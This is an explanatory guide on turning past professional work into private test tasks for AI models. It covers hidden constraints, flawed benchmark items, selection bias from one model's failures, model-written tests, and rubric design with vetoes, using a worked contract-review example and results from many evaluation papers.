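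Claude Opus 4.6 followed the constraint every time it applied, which put it first of ten models on the ordinary score. But it also chose the constrained option in 18% of trials where nothing required it, so its paired score was 0.82 and it dropped to fourth. GPT-5.4 fell from seventh to ninth, while DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second. The margins of error of the top five overlap, so their exact order is uncertain. Still, those five had all scored between 96% and 100% on the ordinary version, which left hardly any room for differences.

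The lawyer could make such a pair by changing one email so that the founders say they intend to run the company for another twenty years. Clause 14 is now nearly harmless, and the sensible advice is to accept it and save the client's goodwill for something else. A model that objects to the clause in both versions is objecting out of habit, but it would have received full marks if tested only on the original.

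There is better evidence that hidden constraints separate models than that tradeoffs do. Li and colleagues excluded any scenario in which both options were still acceptable after the edit, and in real tradeoffs both options are often acceptable to somebody. The case for using tradeoffs therefore rests more on the reasoning above than on experiments.

### Tasks that are hard for the wrong reason

A task can also have a low pass rate because it is broken. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, sorted the faults they found into ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and bad grading. In an arithmetic problem about the total price of popsicles and ice cream bars, the grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so models failed for using the same price format as the question. Some medical questions referred to a photograph or chart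 that the test didn't include.

Such faults can greatly change a model's ranking. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but second from the top after other researchers removed the invalid questions, which were about 5% of the set. When most models can solve nearly every problem, a few bad questions can account for most of the remaining differences between them.

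Tasks with hidden constraints are especially easy to grade badly. When Li and colleagues gave a model judge the same description of the constraint for both versions of a scenario, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in the version where the constraint didn't apply. These grading errors would have made the tasks look extremely hard. With neutral instructions, the judge made no mistakes on the same answers.

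A middling pass rate doesn't prove that a task is good. In the item response model, a broken task has a discrimination, a, near zero. If a is 0, every model has a P of 0.5 whatever its ability, so the task carries no information, even though its 50% pass rate looks ideal. If the key is wrong, a can be negative, because better models give the right answer more often and are marked wrong for it.

In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in tests written by language models. The models that wrote more invalid questions also tended to write less discriminating ones, even among the questions that survived filtering (correlation about −0.62). The researchers conclude that many of these tests look hard because of ambiguity or errors. The correlation comes from only six question-writing models, so it could easily be partly chance. Hofmann and colleagues provide firmer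 evidence from MMLU, where independent reviewers had already marked the faulty questions. A random sample of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 when their method, which favours high discrimination, chose the questions.

### How to tell useful difficulty from noise

Reading a task carefully may not be enough to judge how well it will separate two models. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) describes an attempt to use 42 language models to predict which reading questions separate strong students from weak ones. Asking the models directly was unreliable. It worked better to have a variety of models answer the questions and to calculate from their results how well each question separated strong from weak, but these estimates still had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with the real figures. The study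 concerns students and exam questions, but it is a reason to try tasks on models instead of asking a model to pick the good ones.

The simplest test is to run each task several times on each model. If one model passes four times out of five and the other once, the task may be separating them. If both pass on some runs and fail on others with no clear pattern, the difference on any single run is mostly luck. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measures something similar for whole benchmarks. It defines signal as the largest gap between any two models' scores, divided by the average score, and noise as how much one model's score varies between versions saved late in its training, also relative to the average.

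Suppose two models score 60 and 50 on one test, where each model's score typically varies by 5 points, and 57 and 54 on another, where scores vary by only 1 point. The second test separates the models more clearly despite the smaller gap, because that gap is three times the noise, compared with twice the noise on the first test. Heineman and colleagues found that this ratio of signal (the gap between scores) to noise predicted fairly well whether a ranking of small models would hold for larger ones (a correlation of 0.79), while neither signal nor noise alone was a good predictor. They were studying how developers choose training data, but a user can apply the same idea by measuring noise from repeated runs.

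Repeated runs won't reveal a wrong answer key, since a good model may fail such a task every time. A better check is whether generally stronger models do better on the task. Truong and colleagues used a statistical version of this check to flag 50 suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where the check worked best, human reviewers confirmed flaws in 84% of the flagged questions. Land and Bikel tested whether each question's results fitted a curve that rises with ability or one that falls. They took the 200 questions that best fitted the falling curve, and GPT-5.4, combining several models' judgements, found wrong labels in 95% of them. The 84% figure is safer evidence that the check works because it comes from human reviewers.

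Most users can apply this check only roughly. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, but a law firm might have only four. The firm can still include an old or very cheap model among the four. If that model regularly passes a task that the leading models fail, somebody should read the answers before counting the result.

A more serious weakness of the check is that it assumes a single general ability. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) flagged questions on which weaker models beat stronger ones by more than chance should allow. They flagged 4% to 8% of the questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, depending on which models they used. That is close to the 5% or so that their method could flag by chance. But they flagged 48% to 58% of GPQA, the set of science questions from which GPQA Diamond comes. Some flagged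 questions had wrong keys or duplicate options, but Hu and colleagues point out that a model's specialisation can produce the same pattern. A user who discarded every such task might therefore lose the best evidence that a lower-ranked model suits the job.

The check therefore needs human experts as well. Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of five raters chose the same action, and 41 of their 141 candidates failed this or another requirement. For the contract, the lawyer could give a colleague the same documents, without the finished memo, and ask which clauses to contest. If the colleague misses clause 14 because the lawyer learned about the sale in a phone call, the task is missing a fact that no model could have known either, and the lawyer should add it. If both know the same facts and still disagree about the clause, a model's failure may only mean that its answer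 matches the colleague's. If they agree, and a generally weaker model keeps giving their answer while a stronger one doesn't, the task is worth keeping.

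## How is past work turned into test tasks?

The files from a finished job are good material for a test because they record what the client asked for and what the professional did. But they usually contain the answer, and they often leave out something the professional knew but never wrote down. Most of the work of making a test task is removing the answer and adding the missing information.

### Keeping a log and reading the records

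It's easiest to start with a log, since people who choose test cases from memory tend to pick recent or dramatic ones. An entry needs only the date, the location of the files, what made the job hard, and anything the person learned in conversation. The lawyer's might read: "Hospital contract, clause 14. Founders selling next spring. Nearly missed it." The log can also include tasks that a model got wrong, but these need a separate label, because tasks taken from one model's failures make comparisons with other models unfair.

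Anyone who already uses a model for the work has records of what it did. In their guide on hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar recommend reading these records before writing any tests, a process they call error analysis. Someone who knows the field collects about 100 varied records and reads at least the first 30 without a model's help, noting whatever went wrong. In a long record, the reader can stop at the first failure, since early mistakes often cause later ones. The reader then sorts the notes into named kinds of failure, counts each kind, and keeps reading until new records no longer add a kind or change an existing one.

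Suppose the lawyer reads 30 contract reviews by a model, expecting to find mistakes about the law. The lawyer finds two, but nine of the reviews object to every flaw in the contract, and six mention the client's private plans in comments meant for the other side. The lawyer now knows to look for past jobs that required restraint and discretion, such as the hospital contract.

Husain and Shankar let an AI agent search for similar failures only after a reader has gone through the first 30 records. Using the agent earlier could bias the reader towards whatever it notices. They also keep some randomly chosen records in every batch, because searching by user complaints misses problems nobody reported. They generally advise against writing tests for failures a team has only imagined, since language models can fail in too many ways to predict. They present all this as opinion about what usually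 works, so it deserves less weight than experimental evidence.

### The hospital contract, from raw file to test item

Suppose the lawyer's folder contains the contract as it arrived, a copy with the lawyer's changes, fourteen emails, the memo to the founders, and the signed version. The lawyer first picks the moment when the model will take over, in this case the Monday morning when the contract came in. The lawyer then keeps only the material from before that moment, so the model gets the original contract and nine of the emails.

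One of the nine emails contains the founders' remark about selling the company. The other eight are about invoices and a software fault, but they should stay in the task too, because if the lawyer supplied only the email about the sale, the model could guess that it mattered.

The lawyer learned in a phone call that the hospital group brings in a third of the client's revenue. No document mentions this, so the lawyer adds a dated note of the call to the folder.

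The lawyer next removes any remaining hints. Taking out the memo and the signed contract may not be enough, because someone may have renamed the original file "contract - clause 14 problem", or a comment may survive in the document's hidden data. Once the sale is in the news, a model with a search tool could also look up what the lawyer had to notice in an email. To guard against this, the lawyer can turn search off or change the companies' names.

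The request should stay as the client wrote it: "Can you look this over? We'd like to sign by the 31st." Changing it to "Check whether any termination clause affects the planned sale" would remove the hardest part of the job. Some evidence suggests that such wording matters. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) cut its test requests to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the short versions, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

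The lawyer then writes down the considerations that shaped the advice. The founders wanted to sign quickly and keep the customer happy, so only two objections were worth making, and the sale had to be kept secret from the hospital group. Only the grader sees these notes, because the model has to work out the priorities from the facts. It's best to write them before reading any model's answer, because a persuasive answer can change how people remember their own reasons.

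The lawyer also records what happened afterwards. Say the hospital group accepted the narrower clause 14 within two days but refused the other change. The outcome is useful to know, but it doesn't settle what the right answer was. The quick agreement might mean the lawyer could have asked for more, and sound advice can still turn out badly. The grader should judge an answer by what the lawyer knew on that Monday.

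Finally, the lawyer tosses a coin to assign the item to a working set or a held-back set. The working set is for trying out different instructions and documents. After a dozen rounds of changes, the instructions may suit those particular contracts and do no better on new ones. Husain and Shankar warn that the same problem can occur with model judges, even if none of the test examples appear in the instructions. The lawyer therefore runs the held-back tasks only for real decisions, such as whether to change models.

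The finished item looks like this:

| Part | Contents | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The client's original message | Model and grader |
| Context | Original contract, nine emails, note of the phone call | Model and grader |
| Reference answer | The lawyer's memo and changes to the contract | Grader |
| Unstated constraints | Sign this month, raise few objections, keep the sale private | Grader |
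| Outcome | Clause 14 narrowed, other change refused | Grader |
| Test record | Cutoff date, search off, found hard by the lawyer, held back | Tester |

### How GDPval did this for 44 occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues built 1,320 tasks in much the same way, with at least 30 for each of 44 occupations. They recruited professionals with at least four years' experience (14 on average) and accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and finished work based on something the professional had actually produced.

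At least three people reviewed each task, and the average was five. One reviewer worked in the same occupation as the task's writer and had to confirm that someone else in that occupation could complete the task with the material provided. The lawyer's colleague can do the same check on a smaller scale.

For the 220 public tasks, the graders compared each model's work with the human expert's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. The graders may sometimes have guessed where the work came from, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

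The researchers also sorted the graders' reasons for preferring the human's work. This can help a firm find easy improvements that it would miss if it counted only wins and losses. Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they hadn't fully followed the instructions, whereas GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs had contained black squares. New instructions to check its files as images got rid of them, and the whole set of new instructions raised its win rate by five percentage points.

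A small firm can't match this scale, because the average public task took a professional nearly seven hours to do and a grader almost two hours to review. But the firm has already paid for its own past work, so it mainly has to pay for preparation and grading.

GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, personal information, a company's own software or conversations with other people. Much of the lawyer's work involves at least one of these. A firm can privately test the kinds of jobs that a public benchmark has to exclude, which is a reason to test models on your own work.

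### Real work inside two AI organisations

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a much smaller version that one of the organisation's researchers tried in February 2026. He used three tasks that people there had already done and that he expected to be fairly difficult for AI. He spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get an agent to do each one, and counted it as done only if he would have used the result himself.

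In the first task, Claude Code had to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The new site worked, but many of its predictions were far from those of the original. In the second, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article from survey data that the researcher had already written about. He gave it about forty comments over two rounds of feedback and still felt he would be better off starting again. The third task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and to Epoch AI's website. Claude struggled even to copy the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, got the main text into Substack but made up the footnotes.

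The third task was routine work that takes the researcher about two hours, but he judged the agents to be very bad at it. How hard a task is for people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model, so the log should include some tedious jobs as well as difficult ones.

These trials were good for finding failures but not for comparing models, since different agents attempted different tasks and only one person judged the results. The agents are also well out of date. Anyone copying the design should make sure the model can't open the published original, which was already online in the article task.

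Epoch AI also criticises GDPval in the same piece. Models matched its experts soon after its release, but the economic effects of AI stayed small. The researcher attributes this gap to the usual preference for clean tasks that are easy to run, since most jobs are messier. Slow adoption could also explain part of the gap, so the gap is only weak evidence that the tasks are unrealistic.

OpenAI has measured coding agents' success on a much larger body of its own work. Its researchers give these agents tasks all day, so it doesn't need to reconstruct old ones. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published in September, describes the original method. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and the analysis grouped tasks by how long a person would probably have taken, leaving out those with uncertain outcomes.

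OpenAI updated the method for its November report. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

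The difference between 79% and 25% is a good reason to test on the kind of work you want done, since even within one company an overall success rate would be misleading for both groups of researchers. The difference doesn't show whether a rival's agents would have ranked in a different order.

The rise since March is harder to interpret because, as OpenAI cautions, its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If a team gives them equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is 52%. If four-fifths are monitoring tasks, the rate is 68%, even though the agents haven't improved. Turning a log into a fixed set of tasks avoids this problem.

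### Why one model's failures make an unfair test

The quickest way to collect hard tasks is to save whatever your current model gets wrong. Edward Yang follows a similar rule, admitting only tasks that a leading model has failed. But a test built only from one model's failures is biased against that model.

Suppose models A and B each solve 65 of a user's 100 tasks:

| Tasks | Number | Solved by A | Solved by B |
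|---|---|---|---|
| Both solve | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only A solves | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Only B solves | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Neither solves | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 65 |

The user currently works with A and keeps only the 35 tasks it failed. On that set, A scores 0% and B scores 43%, so B looks far better even though the two are equally good. If the user had started with B, A would have won by the same margin. Switching from A to B would fix 15 tasks and break 15 others, but the test leaves out the 15 it would break.

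Luck causes a related problem when a user compares two setups of the same model. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 40 tasks. It fails about 20 on the first run, and the user rewrites the instructions and retests it on only those 20. The model will pass about 10 of them even if the new instructions are no better than the old ones. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes the same effect on leaderboards, where sorting models by score selects for luck as well as ability. The user can detect the effect by also rerunning the old setup on the 20 tasks, since it too will pass about 10.

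Rerunning doesn't fix the comparison between A and B if A's failures are consistent. Experiments on filtered test sets have found this kind of bias. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied four language datasets and 18 models. Using each model in turn as a filter, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations of the questions, removed the questions the classifiers usually got right, and tested all the models on the rest.

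The remaining questions were harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% after the researchers filtered it with one of the strongest models. Models that shared a base model with the filter did especially badly. The ranking of the others also changed with the choice of filter, partly because their scores were so close that a few questions could change the order.

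The filtered sets also contained more questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Similarly, if a law firm collects only a model's "failures", the collection will contain a disproportionate number of cases on which two good lawyers would disagree.

Phang and colleagues found similar signs in two datasets whose human authors had tried to write questions that particular models would get wrong. That is closer to what Yang does, but the evidence is weaker because it comes from only two datasets. All of these models are very old, so the size of the effect may be different today. The arithmetic in the table requires only that the models fail different tasks, so it applies regardless of their age.

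The most reliable remedy is to choose tasks before seeing any model's answers. The lawyer could take every contract from last year that needed more than three hours or a second opinion. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tests how AI models apply legal rules, the researchers admit picking three tasks because those tasks suited the system they were testing. They then used a random number generator to draw six more from a pool of 153, and committed to the selection before reading the task descriptions. A user with a long log can draw tasks in the same way.

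Writing down the selection rule in advance also helps. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) recommends this for shortened benchmarks, because someone could otherwise adjust the rule until a favoured model won.

If the log contains mostly model failures, the user can run every candidate task on all the shortlisted models and keep the tasks that at least one model failed. In the example, this leaves 50 tasks, of which A and B solve 15 each, so they tie again. The set will still be unfair to A and B when model C comes out next year, because it excludes any task that only C would fail. Dropping tasks that every model passes is fairly safe for a single comparison, since each model loses the same number of passes, but those tasks are worth keeping for later models.

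Another approach, which Bowman and Dahl argue for in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), is to make ordinary tests harder without using models as filters. They agree with the complaints about standard benchmarks that led people to filter them, but would rather broaden the coverage, make the answer keys more consistent and add more questions. For a law firm, this could mean looking for past cases that are harder in general rather than harder for one model.

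Past failures are still useful for checking whether a new model fixes known problems. The user should score them separately and also run the new model on some tasks the old one got right.

### Can a model write the tasks instead?

Preparing old files is slow, and asking a strong model to invent the tasks would be quicker. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) compared model-written questions with human ones from two reading tests: CondaQA, which is about negation, and DROP, which requires reasoning about quantities. GPT-4 Turbo wrote new questions and small edits that would change the answers. After the researchers revised the instructions many times, about 73% of the model's CondaQA questions and 89% of its DROP questions were valid by the tests' original guidelines.

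Sixteen language researchers then compared human and model versions without knowing which was which. To judge validity, they picked the version that was closer to the guidelines, and in five of six comparisons they picked the model's more often than the human's.

The questions were mostly easier, though. Gill and colleagues ran five models on the valid items, and all five scored 17 to 24 points higher on the model-written DROP questions. All five also scored higher on the CondaQA questions before any edits, but the difference was under half a point for Llama 3.3.

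The result is less clear on CondaQA's strictest measure, which requires a model to answer a question correctly for four versions of a passage. Three models did better on the generated sets and Qwen2.5 scored about the same, but Llama 3.3 fell from first place, with 51% on the human-written sets, to last, with 36% on the generated ones. The researchers conclude that generated tests can't yet replace human ones even for ranking models. However, the percentages imply only 43 human-written sets and 44 generated ones, so a 15-point change could easily be due to chance. The evidence that model-written questions are easier is stronger than the evidence that they change the ranking.

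The DROP comparison is also flawed, because DROP's original writers had to come up with questions that an older model, BiDAF, couldn't answer, and Gill and colleagues did not require this of GPT-4 Turbo. Some of the extra difficulty of the human questions may therefore come from this requirement rather than from human authorship.

Newer models might also write harder questions. In *Self-building benchmarks*, a working paper from the Brookings Institution, models wrote and graded exams for tasks in business, management and computing. The best of the 13 models tested had median scores of only 65% to 79%, so the exams weren't trivial. But the researchers say the exams still need considerable validation, and faulty questions could explain some of the lost marks, as Zheng and colleagues suspected of other model-written tests. Only 149 tasks, or 7% of those in the occupations studied, were suitable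 for a text-only exam without tools. A test may also favour the model that wrote it.

For the lawyer, the larger problem is that an invented contract contains only the complications the model generated. Husain and Shankar warn that generated data often lacks the quirks of specialised documents such as legal filings, and can't show how common a failure is in real use. They recommend it mainly for getting started without real records or for testing a known but rare failure. It is safer to have a model draft variations on a real case, such as a version of the founders' email in which they plan to stay, and have the lawyer check them.

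### Keeping the tasks current and private

A set of test tasks goes out of date as the work changes. A new law could invalidate clauses like clause 14, and grading against the old reference answer would then penalise a model for applying the current law. The lawyer can either update the answer or tell the model which date to assume. Models also improve, and Husain and Shankar suggest running tests less often, or retiring them, once everything passes.

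Replacing tasks makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. If a model scored 60% on last year's set and its successor scores 60% on this year's harder one, the successor is probably better. Running the old model on the new set would allow a direct comparison, as long as the provider still offers that model.

Confidentiality can prevent someone from using a task. The hospital contract belongs to a client, who may not have agreed to let the lawyer send it to an AI company for testing. Husain and Shankar suggest first looking for real data that the tester has permission to read, such as records from a client who agrees to share them. If there is none, they suggest working with experts who do have access, then redacting the records, and inventing data only as a last resort. Redaction software misses things and can also remove too much, so somebody has to check the result. Changing the founders'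 names does no harm to the clause 14 task, but deleting their remark about the sale would ruin it.

A private task can also leak into a later model's training data. The risk depends on what the provider does with the text it receives, and its rules may differ between its consumer chatbot and its business service. The lawyer should check whether the provider stores requests, for how long, and whether it may train on them. For the most sensitive files, the firm can run a model on its own computers so that nothing is sent out.

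Running a test normally sends the model's provider only the request and the context. But if a provider's model also grades the results, that provider receives the reference answer and the lawyer's notes too. A user can also reveal the answer earlier, in ordinary use, by telling a chatbot that it missed clause 14 and explaining why the clause matters. The provider may already have the solution to a task taken from such a conversation, so the task belongs in the working set, not among the held-back tasks.

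## How is an answer graded when a good answer depends on unstated tradeoffs?

The lawyer now has a task, a reference memo and private notes on what shaped it. Two models will return memos that differ from the lawyer's and from each other, and both may be acceptable. Grading methods range from running a few lines of code to asking an expert which memo is better. The mechanical methods are cheap to run and consistent, but they check only what someone specified in advance.

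### Five ways to grade

The method that takes the least effort is to run the result, or to run code on it. The guide on hamel.dev gives the example of an assistant that manages contacts. After telling it to add someone, the tester checks that the database has exactly one matching record, and nobody has to label anything. For the hospital contract, code could count the memo's words and search the comments meant for the hospital group for "sale" or "buyer". That search would miss a comment about "the founders' plans for next spring".

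Code can also measure how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, but this is a poor guide to quality. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of European business decisions, tried a standard overlap measure called ROUGE. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 all scored 0.41, although experts rated GPT-5.5 well above GLM-5.2 (3.78 against 3.30 out of 5).

Another method is to list the facts a good answer should contain and check the answer against the list. This catches omissions and wrong figures, and graders usually agree on the results. Each task needs its own list, but checking is quick after that. The method doesn't measure how well the answer uses the facts, so a memo that describes clause 14 perfectly could score well even if it advises the founders to sign it as it stands.

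A rubric can combine such facts with criteria that take judgement, such as whether the advice suits this client. It also shows why an answer lost marks. But it takes a lot of expert time, and it leaves out whatever its writer forgot. For *ProfBench*, by Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025), experts spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, including writing the question and rubric and grading three answers.

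Experts can also compare answers blind, as GDPval's graders did. They may notice a flaw that nobody had listed, such as a tone that would annoy the hospital group. But a comparison only shows which answer is better, and both may be bad. Comparing answers is also slow, and experts disagree. In EuroExec, grading and ranking six answers took an expert about five hours, and the rank correlation between two experts (Kendall's tau) was only 0.34. Ignoring ties, that means they put 67% of pairs in the same order, when chance would give 50%.

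A model judge can cheaply check off facts, apply a rubric or compare answers. One judge that Wang and colleagues tested graded half of their benchmark's 7,347 pairs of answers and criteria for $0.70. But the judge may largely ignore the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 health conversations and reversed the criterion for each, which should have reversed the verdict too. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for answers by Gemma and 32.2% for answers by LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria and some may have been faulty, but a user can easily try the same check by hand on a few answers.

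### A short memo that must not omit one risk

Suppose the founders will read the memo on a phone just before a meeting, so it has to be short. It also has to warn them that clause 14 could ruin the sale of their company. The lawyer knows that the warning matters more than brevity if the two conflict, but the client's request doesn't mention either requirement.

A first attempt at a rubric might say "is concise" and "covers the main risks". Graders will disagree about what these mean, and a brief memo that never mentions clause 14 could get half the marks. This version is easier to apply:

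| Criterion | Effect on the grade | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The memo is at most 300 words long | 1 point | Code |
| It warns that the hospital group could cancel if the founders sell the company | Veto | Person or model judge |
| It advises changing clause 14 before signing | Required decision | Person or model judge |
| It contests at most one other clause | 2 points | Person or model judge |
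| Its new wording would let an ordinary sale go ahead | 2 points | Lawyer |
| Comments meant for the hospital group do not reveal the planned sale | Veto | Person or model judge |

An answer that doesn't meet a veto criterion fails, however good the rest is. It also fails if it doesn't recommend what a required decision calls for. Under this rubric, a 340-word memo that includes the warning loses one point, while a 200-word memo without it fails. The lawyer's unstated tradeoff is now written into the rubric. If the founders would ignore anything over two pages, the lawyer can also add a veto for memos longer than that.

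*RubricArmor* (2026), which describes a system for improving rubrics automatically, says each criterion should check one thing, state the facts the grader needs and not overlap with the others. It also says a rubric should allow alternative correct solutions. A rubric that required the lawyer's own fix for clause 14 would penalise a memo that solved the problem differently, so the criterion in the table describes what the new wording has to achieve.

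### Full marks for the wrong decision

Suppose the lawyer had instead used an ordinary checklist, with one point each for explaining clause 14, connecting it to the sale, proposing new wording, and identifying the contract's other flaws. A memo that does all four and then tells the founders not to sign until the hospital group accepts twelve changes would get 4 out of 4. The memo the lawyer would send contests two clauses and leaves the rest alone, so it would get only 3 because it doesn't identify the other flaws.

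One of EuroExec's published tasks has this weakness. The head of a German grocery chain asks for a one-page memo recommending one of three plans for growth. The company's debt is 3.5 times its yearly operating earnings of €720 million and may not exceed 4 times, so it can borrow another €360 million. The most expensive plan, opening 300 shops in Italy, would cost €1.45 billion. But no item on the eight-item checklist mentions the debt limit, and a memo passes the first item if it clearly recommends any plan and gives reasons for rejecting the others. A memo could therefore recommend borrowing the full €1.45 billion, about four times what the company is allowed to borrow, and still score 8 out of 8 if it included the figures the checklist requires.

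Arnal and colleagues partly guard against this by also having experts score each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities. One of these, reasoning, includes whether the recommendation respects the stated constraints. But the pass mark is an average of 3 across the five qualities, so an answer that scores 1 for reasoning and 4 for everything else passes with 3.4.

The model's actual answer to the grocery question recommended the cheapest approach to Italy, a small trial, and explained the debt limit. One grader gave it credit for 2 of the eight checklist items, and the other for 1.5. Several items require figures that the client never requested and that would be hard to fit on one page, such as spending broken down by year and component. The checklist's author had apparently chosen completeness over brevity without telling the model. The graders also disagreed about the memo's overall quality,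 with one's scores averaging 4.2 across the five qualities and the other's 1.8, although both gave it low marks for reasoning.

Negative points help, but they are weaker than a veto. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), experts weighted each criterion from −10 to +10, giving the most negative weights to errors that make an answer invalid or harmful. If a rubric's positive criteria add up to 100 points, an answer that meets them all but makes one −10 error still gets 90%.

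Equal weights can also hide a basic mistake. *Xpertbench* (2026), from ByteDance, includes a legal rubric with 13 criteria worth 7 points each. The task first asks whether an agreement with a bank is a loan or a factoring contract, which is a sale of unpaid invoices. An answer that gets this wrong fails three criteria but can meet the other ten and score 77%, which is above the best model's average of 65.5% on the benchmark's legal tasks.

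Husain and Shankar suggest reporting two numbers instead of one weighted total. The first is the share of answers that pass every check for problems serious enough to block a release, and the second is the share that pass every check for problems the team can tolerate. The lawyer could use the first number to choose a model and the second to break ties.

A badly chosen veto can do more harm than a badly chosen one-point criterion, because it rejects good answers entirely. The lawyer should keep vetoes for the few points on which a colleague, given the same documents, independently agreed. If the colleague would have accepted clause 14 in return for a higher price, the required decision should allow that too.

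### Why criteria change as the grader reads

The lawyer will probably have to revise the table within the first ten memos. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this problem "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine people who build products on language models use a tool called EvalGen to write checks for a simple task. The task was to identify up to three well-known names in a tweet and describe each in a sentence.

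The participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but they discovered many of them by grading. They added criteria, redefined old ones, and sometimes went back to change earlier grades. One participant who graded before choosing any criteria found rules that weren't in the model's instructions. Another, who had started with the tool's suggestions, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

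Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully settle the criteria before judging the answers. Their study can't establish how common this problem is, because it had only nine volunteers, who spent up to 40 minutes on somebody else's task. A lawyer who has already done the job may change the criteria less. But even this lawyer might realise that the founders need a recommendation only after reading a memo that lays out three options without choosing one.

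*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) found the same pattern in a longer project, in which a team showed experts a chatbot's answers next to a model judge's scores. The experts disagreed with some of the scores, which helped the team find out whether its criteria captured what mattered. But the experts found it tedious to read whole conversations and justify every rating, and the developers came to rely partly on their own sense of what the experts would say. Doing this risks settling the criteria while the experts' views of them are still changing.

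Other researchers now use models to find the missing criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) has a model compare pairs of answers and turn the differences into new criteria. One of these penalises answers that list too many things, as a memo that objects to twelve flaws does. *Rubricon* (2026) generates answers designed to satisfy the current rubric, looks for defects in them, and turns those defects into new criteria. It also drops criteria that weak or evasive answers can meet. The lawyer can look for gaps manually by asking a model for a memo that meets every criterion in the table but would still embarrass the firm. If the model can write one, the rubric is missing a criterion.

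### Does changing the rubric favour one model?

Changing the criteria after reading the answers lets the grader cheat, perhaps without noticing. Suppose the lawyer already likes model A, and A's memo suggests what to do if the hospital group refuses to change clause 14. The lawyer thinks this is a good idea and adds two points for a fallback position, so A benefits from a criterion that its own answer inspired. Model B may have had an equally good idea that the lawyer didn't notice.

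The usual reply is to have the lawyer remove the models' names and shuffle the memos before reading any of them, then grade every memo again once the rubric is final. Husain and Shankar likewise advise relabelling the affected examples whenever graders change a rule. Regrading holds early and late memos to the same standard, and blind grading makes it harder to favour a model on purpose.

This answers most of the objection, but a grader may still recognise a model by its style, and even a blind grader can build the rubric around whichever memo was most striking. It is safer to develop the criteria on a colleague's memo and memos from models that are not on the shortlist, such as an older model. The lawyer can then freeze the rubric before opening the candidates' memos. If a candidate's memo still reveals a serious gap in the rubric, the lawyer can change it and report the scores under both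 versions. If A wins only under the version with the fallback criterion, the choice depends on how much the lawyer cares about fallback positions.

Never changing the criteria would be worse, because the lawyer would then choose a model by a standard they no longer believe in.

### Four benchmarks with expert rubrics

ProfBench, PRBench, XpertBench and EuroExec grade open-ended professional work against criteria that experts wrote or revised for each task.

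| Benchmark | Tasks | Who graded the models | Best score in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProfBench | 80 in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting | Model judge | GPT-5: 65.9% |
| PRBench | 1,100 in law and finance | Model judge | GPT-5 models: 39% in finance and 37% in law, on the hardest half |
| XpertBench | 1,346 in seven fields, with results for 245 | Model judge with an expert-graded example | Claude Opus 4.6: 66.2% |
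| EuroExec | 413 in business | Two experts per answer | Claude Fable 5: 56.9% |

The percentages aren't comparable, because the first three are weighted shares of criteria and EuroExec's is the share of tasks a model "solved". A model solved a task if it met 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 on the five qualities.

The top scores on ProfBench and PRBench date from late 2025 and no longer show what the best models can do. XpertBench also tested GPT-5, which scored 58.7%, behind both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (64.8%). Opus 4.6 has probably been overtaken too, since Fable 5 solved 56.9% of EuroExec and Claude Opus 4.8, which is newer than Opus 4.6, solved only 34.1%. All four papers predate GPT-6 Astra.

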